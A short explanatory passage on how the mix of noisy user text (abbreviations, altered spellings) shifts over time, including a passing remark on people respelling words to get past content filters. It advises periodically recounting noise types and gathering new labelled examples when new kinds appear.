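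Traffic also changes after someone has measured it. A new feature brings new requests. Users who notice that abbreviations fail may stop using them, so last year's log can understate how much noise people would produce if the system could handle it. In 2022, the Perspective API caught altered comments that had fooled it in earlier papers, but people who want to get past a content filter can also change their spellings.

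Companies can deal with some of this by dating their samples and recounting the noise types at regular intervals. If only the proportions have changed, they can update those in the formula and keep the old gains for each type. They need new labelled examples if a new type of noise appears or an existing type changes, such as when people start using new abbreviations.
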